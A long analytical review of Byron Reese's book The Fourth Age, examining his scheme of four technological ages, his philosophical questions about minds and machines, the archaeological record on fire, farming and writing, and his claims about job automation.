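# Byron Reese's The Fourth Age (2018): history in four technological ages

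## The book and its central claim

*The Fourth Age: Smart Robots, Conscious Computers, and the Future of Humanity* is a 2018 book by the technology entrepreneur Byron Reese about what artificial intelligence (AI) and robots may do to human life. Reese argues that technology has fundamentally changed people only three times, and that AI and robots are bringing a fourth change. Much of the book examines why well-informed people disagree so sharply about AI, and which beliefs about matter and minds underlie their disagreement.

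When the book came out, Reese was chief executive and publisher of Gigaom, a technology research company, and hosted the podcast *Voices in AI* (Wiltz, *Who's Afraid of General AI?*, 2018). The first edition appeared on April 24, 2018, ran 336 pages and cost $27, according to NetGalley's listing for early reviewers (*The Fourth Age*, 2018). Atria Books published the paperback on March 17, 2020.

### Three changes so far

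In the opening pages, reprinted in Simon & Schuster's *The Fourth Age*, Reese argues that, set against the whole of human history, little has changed in five thousand years. He lists the usual evidence that the last century transformed everything, including cars, air travel, antibiotics, the end of smallpox and the internet, but points out that people still have parents, schools, governments, weddings, gossip and wars. About 2,300 years ago, the Greek writer Theophrastus sketched a set of human types in *Characters*. One of them, the Garrulous Man, tells his listeners dish by dish what he had for supper, and Reese compares him to someone who posts photos of meals online. Archaeologists have also dug up ancient lead sling bullets engraved with the word "catch," a joke people still understand.

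Reese concludes from examples like these that "things have only really changed three times in human history." He attributes each change to technology, and says a new age begins when a group of interrelated technologies changes people "in fundamental and permanent, even biological, ways." The four ages are those of fire and language (from about 100,000 years ago), agriculture and cities (10,000 years ago), writing and the wheel (5,000 years ago), and now AI and robots.

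The word "even" makes the criterion hard to apply, because it leaves unclear whether biological change is required or is just the most dramatic form a change can take. Reese gave Foerch a looser version in *How AI Will Make Everybody—and Everything—Smarter*, an interview about the book. He said an age starts at an inflection point where many technologies arrive together and alter the course of humanity. This version does not mention biology, and far more episodes in history could meet it.

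The argument from continuity also has a problem, because jewelry, dancing and gossip are almost certainly older than farming. Their survival since 3000 BC is therefore poor evidence that the last five thousand years brought unusually little change. By that measure, the arrival of agriculture would look like a minor event as well. Reese also told Foerch that infant mortality, life expectancy, access to education and the status of women had, with few exceptions, improved over "5,000 years of pretty much nonstop progress." This is consistent with his claim that "little has changed" only if he means that people's nature and basic institutions stayed the same while their living conditions got much better. He probably does, but that is a narrower claim.

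Reese doesn't treat the number of ages as settled. In *The Fourth Age* (2020), an interview on the podcast This Anthro Life, he described asking whether humanity had advanced gradually or in a series of steps with long stretches of growth between them. He chose steps, but said the scheme was "not dogma" and that people could debate how many there were. He argues for a fourth age based on what he calls outsourcing, or handing a human function to a technology. Cooking took over part of digestion, and writing took over part of memory. Reese thinks that if AI and robots can take over thought and action, the change belongs in the same class.

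### Why Reese calls it a philosophy book

Reese wrote the book because experts' disagreement about AI puzzled him. According to Diana (2018), in *The Fourth Age*, the book opens by asking why Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates feared that AI might threaten humanity's survival, while Mark Zuckerberg and the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Pedro Domingos found the idea so far-fetched that it hardly deserved a rebuttal. Experts on other subjects usually disagree within limits, but forecasts about AI range from a golden age to extinction. In a later podcast interview, Squirro's *The Fourth Age*, Reese contrasted this with predictions of a trip to Mars, which one person may expect in 2030 and another in 2080, but nobody expects tomorrow or in 45,000 years.

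Reese's explanation is that these people know roughly the same things but hold different beliefs. He told Wiltz that the subject was "a philosophy question more than a technical question," and he described the book to Squirro as "a philosophy book about artificial intelligence." In the Squirro interview, he said the dispute depends on whether people are machines. If they are, he said, someone will eventually build a mechanical person, and its abilities will double every two years, but if they aren't, no machine can ever do what a person does.

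This is a useful way into the debate, but it can't explain all of the disagreement. Domingos, one of Reese's own examples, is unworried, yet Reese told Wiltz that Domingos believes in a "master algorithm" that could learn everything on the internet and would amount to a general intelligence. So two people can agree that such a machine is possible and still disagree about whether to fear it or when it will come. Reese told Foerch that his podcast guests gave dates from five to 500 years away, which he compared to a dry cleaner promising a shirt in five to 500 days.

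Some of the confusion comes from the term itself. Reese told This Anthro Life that "AI" is like the word "pool," which can mean a game or a place to swim. Narrow AI is a program that does one specific kind of task. It finds patterns in past data and projects them forward. The interviewer recalled the book's example of a sprinkler system that detects moisture and turns the water on or off. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can, like the robot C-3PO in *Star Wars*. Reese said that Musk and Hawking meant AGI when they warned about AI, whereas the main worry about narrow AI is that it may take jobs.

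Reese thinks narrow AI and AGI are probably unrelated technologies. He estimated to Foerch that about 60 percent of his podcast guests also doubted that narrow AI would develop into AGI. In 2020 he said that nobody knew how to build AGI and that almost all the money went into narrow AI. The two have since become harder to distinguish, because a single language model can now write prose, program computers and prove theorems, although it still learns by finding patterns in data about the past.

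### The three foundational questions

Reese sorts the underlying beliefs with three multiple-choice questions. The first is what the universe is made of. *The Big Questions* (Reese, 2018), a three-part excerpt that Gigaom ran when the book came out, gives the choices as monism and dualism. Monists believe that there is only one kind of stuff, atoms, and that physics ultimately explains everything, because it explains chemistry, which explains biology, which explains life, which explains consciousness. Reese's examples are the Greek philosopher Democritus and the biologist Francis Crick, who held that a person's joys, memories and sense of free will are just the behavior of nerve cells and their molecules. Reese says that most scientists take this view, but that it bothers other people because it leaves little room for free will, puts a person in the same category as an iPhone or a turnip,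 and offers no obvious basis for a universal morality.

Dualists think there is something besides atoms. It may be spiritual, such as a soul, but an atheist can also be a dualist by thinking that the experience of hope or regret isn't physical, even if something physical in the brain sets it off. Reese's main modern argument for dualism is the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a gray room, reading from a gray screen. One day she leaves and sees color for the first time. Reese tells readers who think she learns something that they are dualists, because what she learned must lie outside physics.

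That conclusion is premature. Many physicalists accept that Mary gains something, but say it is an ability, such as recognizing or imagining red, or a new way of grasping a fact she already knew. Neither requires a second kind of stuff, and Jackson himself later gave up the argument's conclusion. Reese does give an old objection to dualism, which is that it's hard to explain how wanting a sandwich can make a body get up and make one if minds aren't physical. He asks anyone who fits neither label to count as a dualist, since he only needs to know whether a reader is a monist. Whether a reader is a monist bears on computers because machines can already sense temperature, but it is an open question whether one could ever feel pain.

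The second question is what humans are, and Reese offers three answers: machines, animals or humans. People who choose "machines" think that everything in the body, including consciousness, is mechanical. On this view, an atom-by-atom copy of you would go to your office tomorrow and do your job. Reese tests this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a teleporter that takes a person apart cell by cell, sends the data to Mars and builds an identical person there. Someone who believes that people are machines should have no philosophical objection to using it. Reese suspects that most people would regard the person on Mars as a creepy double, but they would then have to explain what the copy lacks.

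Those who answer "animals" think that life has some quality that machines lack, though science may one day explain it. For them, the question about AI is whether a computer could be alive. Those who answer "humans" agree that people have mechanical bodies and are alive like other animals, but think that something else puts them in a category of their own. Candidates include consciousness, a soul, complex language and abstract reasoning. A unique ability isn't always enough to define humanity. Humans are the only creatures that cook, Reese writes, but nobody would call a magpie in Borneo human if it were found dropping crabs into fires and eating them later. A magpie that invented writing and composed limericks would be harder to classify.

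The third question is about the self, the "I" that seems to sit behind the eyes. One answer Reese gives is that the self is a trick of the brain, in the sense of a clever solution rather than a deception. The brain blends sight, smell and the other senses into one experience, and it lets only one of its many processes hold attention at a time. If a grizzly bear walks into a coffee shop where someone is trying to remember a song lyric, the part of the brain that detects danger takes over their attention without any central manager deciding that it should. Reese says most brain scientists hold this view.

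Another answer is that the self is an emergent mind. Emergence happens when interacting parts produce a whole with properties that none of the parts has. An ant colony builds nests, digs tunnels and moves workers from job to job, though no ant runs it. Similarly, a person can have a sense of humor though none of their forty trillion cells has one. This answer differs from the "trick" answer mainly in how much it leaves unexplained. The remaining answer is the soul, which Reese thinks most people would choose. Science can neither prove nor disprove the soul because it is outside the physical world. A reader may believe in all of these things at once, so Reese asks which of them is "you."

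### The cargo cults

Reese illustrates the point with a story from the Second World War, which AI and Faith's review *The Fourth Age* quotes at length. Islanders in Melanesia watched American forces clear runways and build towers, after which planes landed with enormous amounts of cargo. Some islanders then built their own runways and towers out of bamboo, made radios from coconuts and drilled with wooden guns, but no planes came. These movements became known as cargo cults. Reese asks whether people trying to build a conscious computer are in the same position, copying what a mind looks like from the outside and waiting for consciousness to appear.

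He means this as a question. The story shows that a good imitation can lack whatever makes the original work. We know the bamboo runways lacked an air force and its supply lines, but monists and dualists disagree about whether a computer that behaves intelligently lacks anything comparable, so the story can't settle the question. The writer Kevin Kelly had already used the image in the AI debate a year earlier, in his skeptical essay on superhuman AI, *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017).

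### Reese's own answer

Reese told Foerch that he had written "a book that never tells what I believe." This describes how he handles the question of machines, but it can't apply to his claim about three changes, which he makes in the first person. In interviews he has said more openly that he doesn't think people are machines and doubts that anyone will build AGI, though how firmly he says so varies. In 2018 he told Wiltz that AGI, if possible at all, would have to evolve because nobody could engineer it, and that he didn't exactly disbelieve in it. In 2020 he said of people being machines, "I don't know that we're not." By the Squirro interview he was "absolutely" in the "no" camp.

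Reese gave This Anthro Life three reasons. First, scientists don't understand how the brain works. He pointed to the OpenWorm project, whose researchers had been trying to model a worm with only 302 neurons and weren't sure it could be done. Second, scientists don't understand how a brain gives rise to a mind, with its emotions and ideas. Third, they understand least about consciousness, which lets a person feel warmth where a computer would only measure temperature.

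The first reason is a good one for doubting that anyone will soon copy a brain. It is much weaker against building intelligence some other way, and Reese says that AI research has borrowed very little from human reasoning. The point about minds has a similar gap, because if a mind can emerge from cells that have no creativity of their own, one might also emerge from chips. The argument therefore depends mostly on consciousness, for which there is no agreed test.

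Reese also had a more practical argument, based on transfer learning, the ability to apply what one has learned to a new situation. He asked Wiltz to imagine one trout in a river and an identical one in a bottle of formaldehyde. People can say at once whether the two weigh the same or are the same temperature, without ever having seen them, and Reese thought machine learning could never do this. Language models now answer such questions easily, so this part of his case is much weaker today.

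Reese knows that his view is unusual among people who work on AI. In 2020 he told This Anthro Life that he had asked more than 100 podcast guests whether they believed AGI would be built, and that about 95 percent said yes. One of the few who said no, the investor Esther Dyson, answered that machines don't have souls. In the later Squirro interview he put the count at 97 out of 100. He contrasted this with general audiences, where only about 20 percent of people say that they themselves are machines.

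These numbers are anecdotal. Reese picked the guests, most of whom worked in AI, and he was recalling their answers in conversation. He also switches between two questions, whether AGI is possible and whether people are machines, as though a yes to one were a yes to the other. The wording matters a good deal, since Reese told Wiltz in 2018 that most guests said no when he asked whether AGI was possible with the techniques of the time.

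## The first three ages and how the history holds up

Reese's case for a fourth age depends partly on the three before it. To judge whether AI belongs with fire, farming and writing, it helps to know whether those changed people in the way he describes, and roughly when. He describes each age as a chain in which one invention leads to the next. The archaeologists and historians who worked out the dates weren't writing about Reese, so the comparisons with his book are this report's.

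### Fire and language

Reese says nobody knows when individuals first used fire, but he thinks there is "pretty good evidence" that people had "widespread mastery" of it around 100,000 years ago. Fire gave them light, warmth and protection from animals, but its greatest benefit was cooking. Heat unwinds the proteins in meat and breaks down starch and cellulose in plants, so people could eat more kinds of food and get more energy from it. The extra calories let them grow brains with three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or a chimpanzee's. The human brain uses 20 percent of the calories a person eats. These larger brains produced language, and language made brains bigger still, because people can't think some thoughts without words. With language, a dozen people could coordinate a mammoth hunt. They could also learn about dangers from one another without each getting hurt.

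The dates don't fit this chain. In June 2026 researchers reported signs of fire between 1.07 and 1.79 million years old in South Africa's Wonderwerk Cave. They shone light of particular wavelengths on hundreds of tiny bones from owl pellets, because intensely heated bone gives off a distinctive glow. The burned bones lay about 30 meters inside the cave, too far for a wildfire to reach, according to Popular Archeology's *Ancient fire record rewritten*. The team thinks early humans, probably *Homo erectus*, carried natural fire into the cave several times and kept it going, perhaps with owl pellets as fuel, but doesn't think they could start a fire. Juan Manuel Jiménez Arenas, an archaeologist outside the project, found the location persuasive but wanted more direct evidence of what the fire was for, such as cooked food. Phelan (2026) reports both views in *Humans Were Using Fire Long Before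 Scientists Thought Possible, Study Says*.

People also learned to make fire long before 100,000 years ago. At Barnham in Suffolk, England, a team led by the British Museum found baked clay, heat-fractured flint hand axes, and two fragments of iron pyrite, a mineral that throws sparks when struck against flint. The finds are about 400,000 years old, whereas the oldest previously known evidence of fire-making was about 50,000 years old, according to PBS's *Humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than previously thought, study finds* (2025). The fire-makers were probably early Neanderthals, according to the University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025), so they weren't the people whose history Reese tells.

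Reese couldn't have known about either find in 2018, though members of the Wonderwerk team had already published evidence of million-year-old fire there in 2012. He could also reply that "widespread mastery" came later than first use, and it probably did, but that wouldn't resolve the problem with brain growth. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen studies of the space inside fossil skulls and found that brains grew from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and again from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* describes a more gradual increase within each species, which sped up in later ones. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* emphasizes long periods without growth, but still reports a fourfold increase over some seven million years, from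 about 350 milliliters to a peak average of 1,499. These studies differ on the pattern, but none of them puts the main growth after 100,000 years ago. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, already held brains of modern size.

Cooking may still have led to larger brains, but at a much earlier date. In Harvard University's summary of his argument, the primatologist Richard Wrangham puts the change about 1.8 million years ago, when *Homo erectus* appeared with a bigger brain and smaller guts, jaws and teeth. At the time, physical evidence of fire went back only about 800,000 years, so the Wonderwerk find closes much of the gap. But if Gingerich's dates are right, brains stopped growing for 800,000 years while at least some *Homo erectus* had fire. Cooking may have made a larger brain possible without being enough to produce one.

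Of these steps, language is the hardest to date, because speech leaves no fossils and linguists can't reach back far enough by comparing living languages. Reese cites a 2013 study that traced 23 words, including "mother" and "ashes," back 15,000 years, and many linguists doubt even that. Fire use began over a million years ago, fire-making at least 400,000 years ago, and language at some unknown time, so Reese's first age looks more like a process lasting over a million years than a sudden step.

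### Farming, cities and the division of labor

Reese puts the human population at about 200,000 early in the first age and four million when farming began 10,000 years ago. Farming made people settle down, which led to cities. For Reese, though, the main development was the division of labor, which cities made possible. He told This Anthro Life in 2020, "I actually don't think agriculture is the thing," and said the same of the city.

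His reason is economic. A farmer living far from any neighbor has to make his own soap and sew his own clothes, and does most of it badly. In a city, people can each do one job well and trade for the rest, so everyone gets richer without working harder. Reese counts this as one of only three "free lunches" in economics, along with trade and better technology. He borrows an example from the economist Leonard Read, who pointed out that nobody knows how to make a pencil from scratch, because thousands of strangers each do a small part of the work.

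Reese acknowledges the harm that farming did. He thinks hunter-gatherers mostly shared because anyone might fall ill and need help, and because they had no way to store wealth. Farmers could own land, cattle and grain, which produced more wealth and passed to their children. Reese says this led to inequality, slavery and aristocracy, and to walls and weapons to protect what the city had stored. Rulers could also starve their opponents by withholding food. But he doesn't think life was better before farming. He cites Steven Pinker's estimate that nearly one in six ancient hunter-gatherers died at the hands of another person, compared with one in thirty people in the twentieth century.

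The date for farming is about right, at least for the Near East, but the order of events is doubtful. Some people there lived in settled villages more than a thousand years before they farmed. One such village was Abu Hureyra in Syria, which Reese lists among his early cities. At Göbekli Tepe in Turkey, people who lived on wild plants and animals put up huge carved pillars around 9500 BC. Observatory's *Prologue* goes further and argues that ritual sites from as early as 12,000 BC had all the important characteristics of towns. That is one author's reading, and a painted cave is very different from a town, but people clearly could gather and build together before they had crops. In some places, settling down may have led to farming.

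The bigger problem is that cities came so late. Çatalhöyük, another of Reese's examples, held perhaps a few thousand people in similar houses, and archaeologists haven't found a clear market or palace there. Farmers built the first true cities only after learning to use great rivers such as the Tigris and Euphrates for irrigation and transport, according to *farmers foragers fossils* (2021), a page of extracts apparently from the historian Ian Morris. Uruk in Mesopotamia, usually considered the first large city, grew up in the fourth millennium BC. There were specialists before that, and hunter-gatherers divided work by age and sex, but full-time potters, priests and scribes became numerous only in cities like Uruk. So the specialization that Reese considers the most important change of his second age mostly happened near the start of his third.

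Inequality and violence don't correspond neatly to farming either. Native peoples of the Pacific Northwest had hereditary nobles and kept slaves, though they lived mainly on fish and other wild foods. They could dry and store salmon, which fits Reese's point about wealth but means that storage mattered more than crops. If Pinker's estimate is right, people killed each other at high rates long before they had granaries to fight over. Farming and cities added the ability to feed and equip an army.

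### Writing and the wheel

Reese's third age starts 5,000 years ago with writing and the wheel. According to Diana's summary of the chapter, writing let a person's knowledge survive them and travel, and the wheel increased trade and travel. Lifeclub's *The Fourth Age Summary and Review* adds money as a third invention. In 2020 Reese told This Anthro Life that writing and the wheel together gave people "everything you needed for nation states," because rulers could proclaim laws, move troops and collect taxes. According to one reader's notes, *The Fourth Age*, the state then led to codes of law, courts and lawyers, and empires led to roads, which mixed cultures and changed what people wore and ate.

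Reese also said that the two inventions appeared at the same time by coincidence. That is a strange concession, because he defines an age by a group of *interrelated* technologies. The two might still count as interrelated if they became related only through use, but so would many other pairs of inventions.

Taxes are the strongest part of Reese's case. Early Sumerian writing was mostly bookkeeping, according to UC San Diego, and a government that can record who owes what has an obvious advantage. But the tax collectors may have come first. In *A History of Mass Communication*, Irving Fang describes communities growing and conquests uniting them, followed by governments, priests and tax collectors. Only then, in his account, did all this "getting and giving" require writing. Law codes took much longer. The oldest surviving one, that of Ur-Nammu, dates from about 2100 BC, more than a thousand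 years after the first writing. Most Sumerian soldiers presumably walked, since Sumer's main transport animal was the ass, and horses and their war chariots arrived about a thousand years later.

The Inca state is a harder test. In the fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries, the Inca ruled perhaps ten million people along the Andes with no wheeled vehicles and no writing in the usual sense. They taxed people mainly in labor. Officials recorded censuses and obligations on quipus, knotted cords in which the type and position of a knot stood for a number. Relay runners carried messages along some 25,000 miles of road. Soldiers and llamas used the same roads, many of which had stairs that would have stopped a cart. The Inca could therefore do all three things that Reese thinks a state needs writing and wheels to do.

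Reese has a partial answer, which is that a quipu outsources memory just as writing does, by storing information outside anyone's head. That seems right to me about memory, but it replaces his claim about writing with a broader one about record-keeping, and it doesn't address the wheel.

Mesoamerica also fits the third age poorly. Lifeclub's summary lists Central America among that age's great civilizations. The Maya could write, but people in the region put wheels only on small figurines.

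"Nation state" is also the wrong term. It usually means a state whose people think of themselves as one nation, and most historians date it to the last few centuries. Sumer had writing and wheels for hundreds of years while it was still divided into rival cities, and the empires that followed ruled many peoples at once. If Reese means a large state with officials, taxes and laws, his argument is more plausible, though the Inca ran such a state without writing or the wheel.

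### The missing Industrial Revolution

Reese's scheme has no separate age for steam, coal and factories, so the steam locomotive falls in the third age along with the Sumerian cart. AI and Faith's review puts "a host of labor-saving inventions" in that age, and Lifeclub calls the computer its last big invention.

The Industrial Revolution meets Reese's own criterion. Its technologies were interrelated, since steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that fueled them, and railways carried the coal and used iron from the ironworks. The change was also fundamental. The Maddison Project, which compiles historical income estimates, puts world output per person at about $1,100 in 1820 and about $15,000 in 2018, in 2011 dollars. Average life expectancy worldwide was about 29 years in 1800 and is about 73 now. Before 1800, better technology mostly led to more people rather than richer ones,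 which is hard to reconcile with the 5,000 years of nearly nonstop progress that Reese described to Foerch.

Whether the change was biological depends on what "biological" means. European men grew about 11 centimeters taller between the 1870s and 1980, according to the economist Timothy Hatton, but better food and less disease explain most of that, not new genes. Farming did change genes, such as by favoring people who could digest milk as adults. Writing has no comparable genetic effect, although learning to read does alter a person's brain. So writing and the wheel probably did not change people biologically if the word means genetically, but industry did if the word includes changes that each generation acquires by growing up in a new environment.

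Industry seems to pass the outsourcing test too, because engines took over work that muscles had done. Reese could answer that oxen and waterwheels had already taken over some of that work, and that steam only extended the change. But the same answer would weaken his case for robots, which he credits with taking over human action.

Giving steam all the credit is open to objection, because vaccines, clean water and later antibiotics account for much of the gain in life expectancy, and early factory towns were deadly places to live. Unless the industrial age is defined to include the science and public health that came with it, the figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

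Leaving industry out has the advantage of keeping attention on speech, specialization and memory, which are closer to thought than a steam engine is. It also fits Reese's point that people in 3000 BC already had families, governments and gossip. But the scheme leaves out the largest measured improvement in living conditions in history. It also leaves out the best-documented earlier case of machines replacing human work, which is an odd omission from a book with so much about robots and jobs.

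### Other ways to divide history

Other writers divide history into different ages because they measure different things. The economist Robin Hanson uses the growth rate of the world economy and finds three eras: foraging, farming and industry. He estimates that the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Writing and the wheel don't get their own era because they didn't produce a comparable jump in growth. Hanson's scheme is easier to test than Reese's, although its estimates for early periods are very uncertain. Growth rates also can't show whether people began to think or live differently.

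Reese's scheme has no separate age for industry, which is where Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, begins. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016), Schwab counts steam and railways from about 1760, electricity and mass production from the late nineteenth century, computers from the 1960s, and now a fourth revolution that includes AI, robotics and biotechnology. Both men count to four, but all of Schwab's revolutions fit into roughly the last 5 percent of Reese's third age. Diana likes Reese's book but uses a simpler scheme with two past tipping points, the shifts to agriculture and to industry.

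Reese would probably not mind much, since he told This Anthro Life that his choice of a third age was "so arguable." That is reasonable, because no fact settles how many ages there have been. But it weakens the claim that technology has changed people only three times. If others can reasonably count six or eight such changes, adding AI to the list is a less dramatic claim.

### Reese's second version

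Four years later, in *Stories, Dice, and Rocks That Think* (2022), Reese divided history differently. He describes how humans learned to imagine and predict the future in three acts: language, probability theory and the computer chip. In This Anthro Life's *How Humans Learned to See the Future with Byron Reese* (2022), he dates the second act to 1652, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to split the pot fairly in an unfinished game of chance. (Their letters on it are from 1654.) If Harry leads Tom by two points to one in a best-of-five coin-toss game, Tom can win only by taking both remaining tosses, which happens one time in four, so Harry should get three-quarters of the money. Reese thinks this sort of reasoning made insurance and modern finance possible. The third act begins in 1952, his date for the first transistor computer.

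Reese's later book, *Stories, Dice, And Rocks That Think*, changes his account of language, though it isn't exactly a retraction because it asks a different question. In his own summary of the book, he puts symbolic language at 50,000 to 70,000 years ago in one place and 70,000 or 80,000 in another, instead of 100,000. He now suggests that a small mutation changed people's brains, whereas in *The Fourth Age* cooking fed the growth of brains that then produced language. This avoids the problem with the dates of brain growth, but it relies on a mutation that nobody has identified.

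Reese's main evidence is how suddenly art appears. He says the record contains no art until the beautiful paintings in Chauvet Cave in France, from about 30,000 BC, but people at Blombos Cave in South Africa engraved patterns on ochre more than 70,000 years ago, and a painting of a pig and human-like figures on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi is at least 51,200 years old. Reese also argues that *Homo erectus* had nothing in common with us mentally, because it made the same hand axe for over a million years, much as beavers keep building the same dam. The Wonderwerk find makes that harder to believe, because carrying fire into a cave and keeping it fed is unlike anything beavers do.

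*The Fourth Age* puts the computer at the end of the third age and starts the fourth with AI and robots. The 2022 book instead starts its last act with the computer chip, so AI arrives partway through a change that began in the 1950s.

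## The fourth age and what it means for work

### Outsourcing thought and action

Reese gives AI and robots their own age because people could outsource thought and action to them, much as they outsourced part of digestion to cooking and part of memory to writing. In *Robots will not take over most jobs*, a 2019 ZDNet interview with Hall, he asked, if machines think and act, "what then are humans for?"

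Reese also compares AI with the internet. He told This Anthro Life that the internet changed the world even though engineers only connected computers so that they could exchange data, which involves "no smarts." He expects far more from a technology that could make everybody smarter.

Outsourcing is hard to use as a test for a new age because it comes in degrees. Pocket calculators took over arithmetic, which is a form of thinking, but nobody says they began a new age. Even cooking and writing replaced only part of the work of digestion and memory. Reese can put AI in the same class as writing only if people hand over a large share of their thinking to it, and the size of that share also matters a great deal for jobs.

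### Three outcomes for jobs

According to Diana, Reese considers three outcomes: robots take all the jobs, some of them, or none. Reese told Squirro that whether automation will take all the jobs depends on whether people are machines.

If people are machines, then engineers can in principle build a machine that does anything a person does, and go on improving it. Robots could then take all the jobs, because they could also do any new kinds of work that appeared.

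If people aren't machines, robots can't acquire some human abilities, so they can't take every job. They might still take some jobs for good if old jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, or if the people who lose the old jobs can't do the new ones. If new jobs keep pace and workers can move into them, there might be no lasting net loss.

The future of work depends less on whether people are machines than Reese suggests. A self-driving car can replace a taxi driver without being conscious, so people could be more than machines and still lose most of their jobs. Even if people are machines, they could keep their jobs for a long time, because copying them might cost too much or customers might prefer a human nurse.

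### What the 47 percent means

In the chapter on job losses, Reese shows that the fear of losing work to technology is old, quoting the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 warning of "technological unemployment" and similar passages from 1978 and 1995. He then discusses three studies whose numbers made headlines. He is right that journalists exaggerated the findings, but he misdescribes two of the studies.

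The most famous number comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which put about 47 percent of US employment at risk. Frey and Osborne meant whole occupations, though Reese says they meant that machines would take over "some tasks within 47 percent of jobs." With a group of machine learning researchers, they marked 70 occupations 1 or 0, giving a 1 only if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do every task involved. They also took nine ratings of each occupation from a US government database, covering such things as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and cramped work spaces. They then used an algorithm to find how the ratings related to the marks and to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. The 47 percent is the share of workers whose occupation scored above 0.7.

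To check the algorithm, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the marked occupations and had it predict the marks for the other half. It scored nearly 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This shows that their judgments followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right.

Reese supports his reading with a sentence from the paper's limitations section, in which Frey and Osborne say they don't capture variation within an occupation when computers free up time for other tasks. He leaves out the first half of the sentence, where they explain that this is because their probabilities "describe the likelihood of an occupation being fully automated." In interviews he gave a different explanation of the number, telling Hall, and later El Koubi in *Byron Reese*, that it meant 47 percent of the things people do in their jobs, which isn't in the paper either.

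Reese is right about a more important point, though, which is that the headlines about computers taking half of all jobs in twenty years were wrong. Frey and Osborne were estimating what technology might make possible over "perhaps a decade or two." They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," since wages, regulation and public resistance would all affect the outcome. Reese quotes this disclaimer, which is enough to make his point without the mistaken claim about tasks.

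Reese gets the next study's method backwards. He says that a 2016 report from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, used a "whole job" method and found that only 9 percent of jobs could be lost. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) did find 9 percent, both for the US and on average across 21 countries, but they used an approach they call task-based. They criticized Frey and Osborne for assuming that machines replace whole occupations. Arntz and colleagues used a survey of what individual workers do, and found that even people in high-risk occupations do some things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face.

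Reese would have had a better argument if he had correctly said that Frey and Osborne did mean whole occupations, and that their number fell by four-fifths when Arntz and colleagues looked at what people in those occupations do. But he would also have had to address the rest of the OECD paper, in which Arntz and colleagues expected workers with few qualifications to bear most of the costs and thought rising inequality was a more likely problem than mass unemployment.

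Reese reads the last study correctly. In *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*, published in McKinsey Quarterly, Chui, Manyika and Miremadi (2015) estimated that existing technology could automate as many as 45 percent of the activities people are paid to perform, not of jobs. They estimated that technology could fully automate fewer than 5 percent of occupations, but could automate at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of them.

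Even so, an occupation can survive while many of the people in it lose their jobs. If software does half the work of ten claims clerks, five clerks can do the rest, and their employer has a reason to keep all ten only if the amount of work doubles. Reese told El Koubi that there are more bank tellers now than before the cash machine. That was true for decades, partly because the machines made branches cheaper and banks opened more of them. But by the time Reese said this, US teller numbers had already fallen a long way as customers moved to online banking.

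He also told Squirro that he now asks people who worry about jobs to name one that technology has eliminated in the last five years. Most people can't, but this is a weak test because occupations rarely disappear completely. The US still has farmers, though farming's share of workers fell from around 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent today.

### The pizza restaurant and the radiologist

Reese also argues that people underestimate how much skill ordinary jobs take. Frey and Osborne gave waiters and short-order cooks a 94 percent chance of computerization, so he imagines a pizza restaurant whose owner replaces its one waiter and one cook with robots and leaves for Bermuda. The robot waiter understands twenty languages and takes orders perfectly, but neither robot can clean up a spilled drink. A small dog trips the waiter, and it can't get up. Maggots get into the cheese, and when customers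 complain, the robots make them more pizza with the same cheese. Two Boy Scouts ask whether the pipe on the roof should be smoking. Boys in Richard Nixon masks order a pizza with twenty times the normal sauce, and the only result is that the whole franchise bans Nixon. A customer chokes to death while the robot asks him to repeat his order. The fire marshal closes the restaurant before the owner has boarded the plane.

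The story illustrates well how much of a job is dealing with things that aren't in the job description. Frey and Osborne seem to have had the same intuition. Waiters were among the 70 occupations they marked by hand, and they marked them 0, for not automatable. The algorithm still gave waiters a 94 percent risk, probably because none of the nine ratings measures the ability to notice problems like the maggots. It also gave tour guides a 91 percent risk and travel guides 6 percent, which is hard to believe.

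But the restaurant fails because the owner left nobody in charge. A more sensible owner would keep one of the two employees to mop the floor, check the cheese and call an ambulance, but would still lay off the other and let the robots do the rest.

In *Are Low-skilled Jobs More Vulnerable to Automation?*, another excerpt from the book, Reese (2018) argues that a waiter's job would require more skill from a robot than the job of a radiologist who interprets CT scans. A waiter needs hundreds of skills, from spotting rancid meat to cleaning up baby vomit, while the radiologist's job is "just data in, probabilities out." Waiters earn less because so many people have their skills. Reese connects the comparison with Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which is that engineers often find it easier to make computers do things that are hard for people, such as playing chess,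 than things any child can do. Frey and Osborne rank the two jobs in the opposite order, giving physicians and surgeons, the category that includes radiologists, a 0.4 percent chance of automation.

Radiologists have since become a test case. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them, because AI would do better within five years, or possibly ten. But in 2025 the US was short of radiologists and offered a record number of training places, as Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress*. AI can read many kinds of scan well, but Mousa cites a study of three hospitals where radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients and oversee scans. And when scans become quicker to read, doctors tend to order more of them. So Reese underestimated the radiologist, much as he thinks other people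 underestimate the waiter.

### Which outcome Reese expects

Reese claims that the book keeps his opinions out of it, and he also said so in a podcast interview, Ruh Global's *Transcript for Episode 113* (2018), but he gives his opinion on jobs too. He writes that new technology is unlikely to end "our two-hundred-year run of plenty of jobs and rising wages." When Johnson, an editor at a staffing-industry magazine, asked him which of the three outcomes was most likely, he said, "I don't think we have anything to worry about." He told Hall that "most jobs are robot-proof" within the time frame of the people who hold them now, but fifty years out, he said, "who knows."

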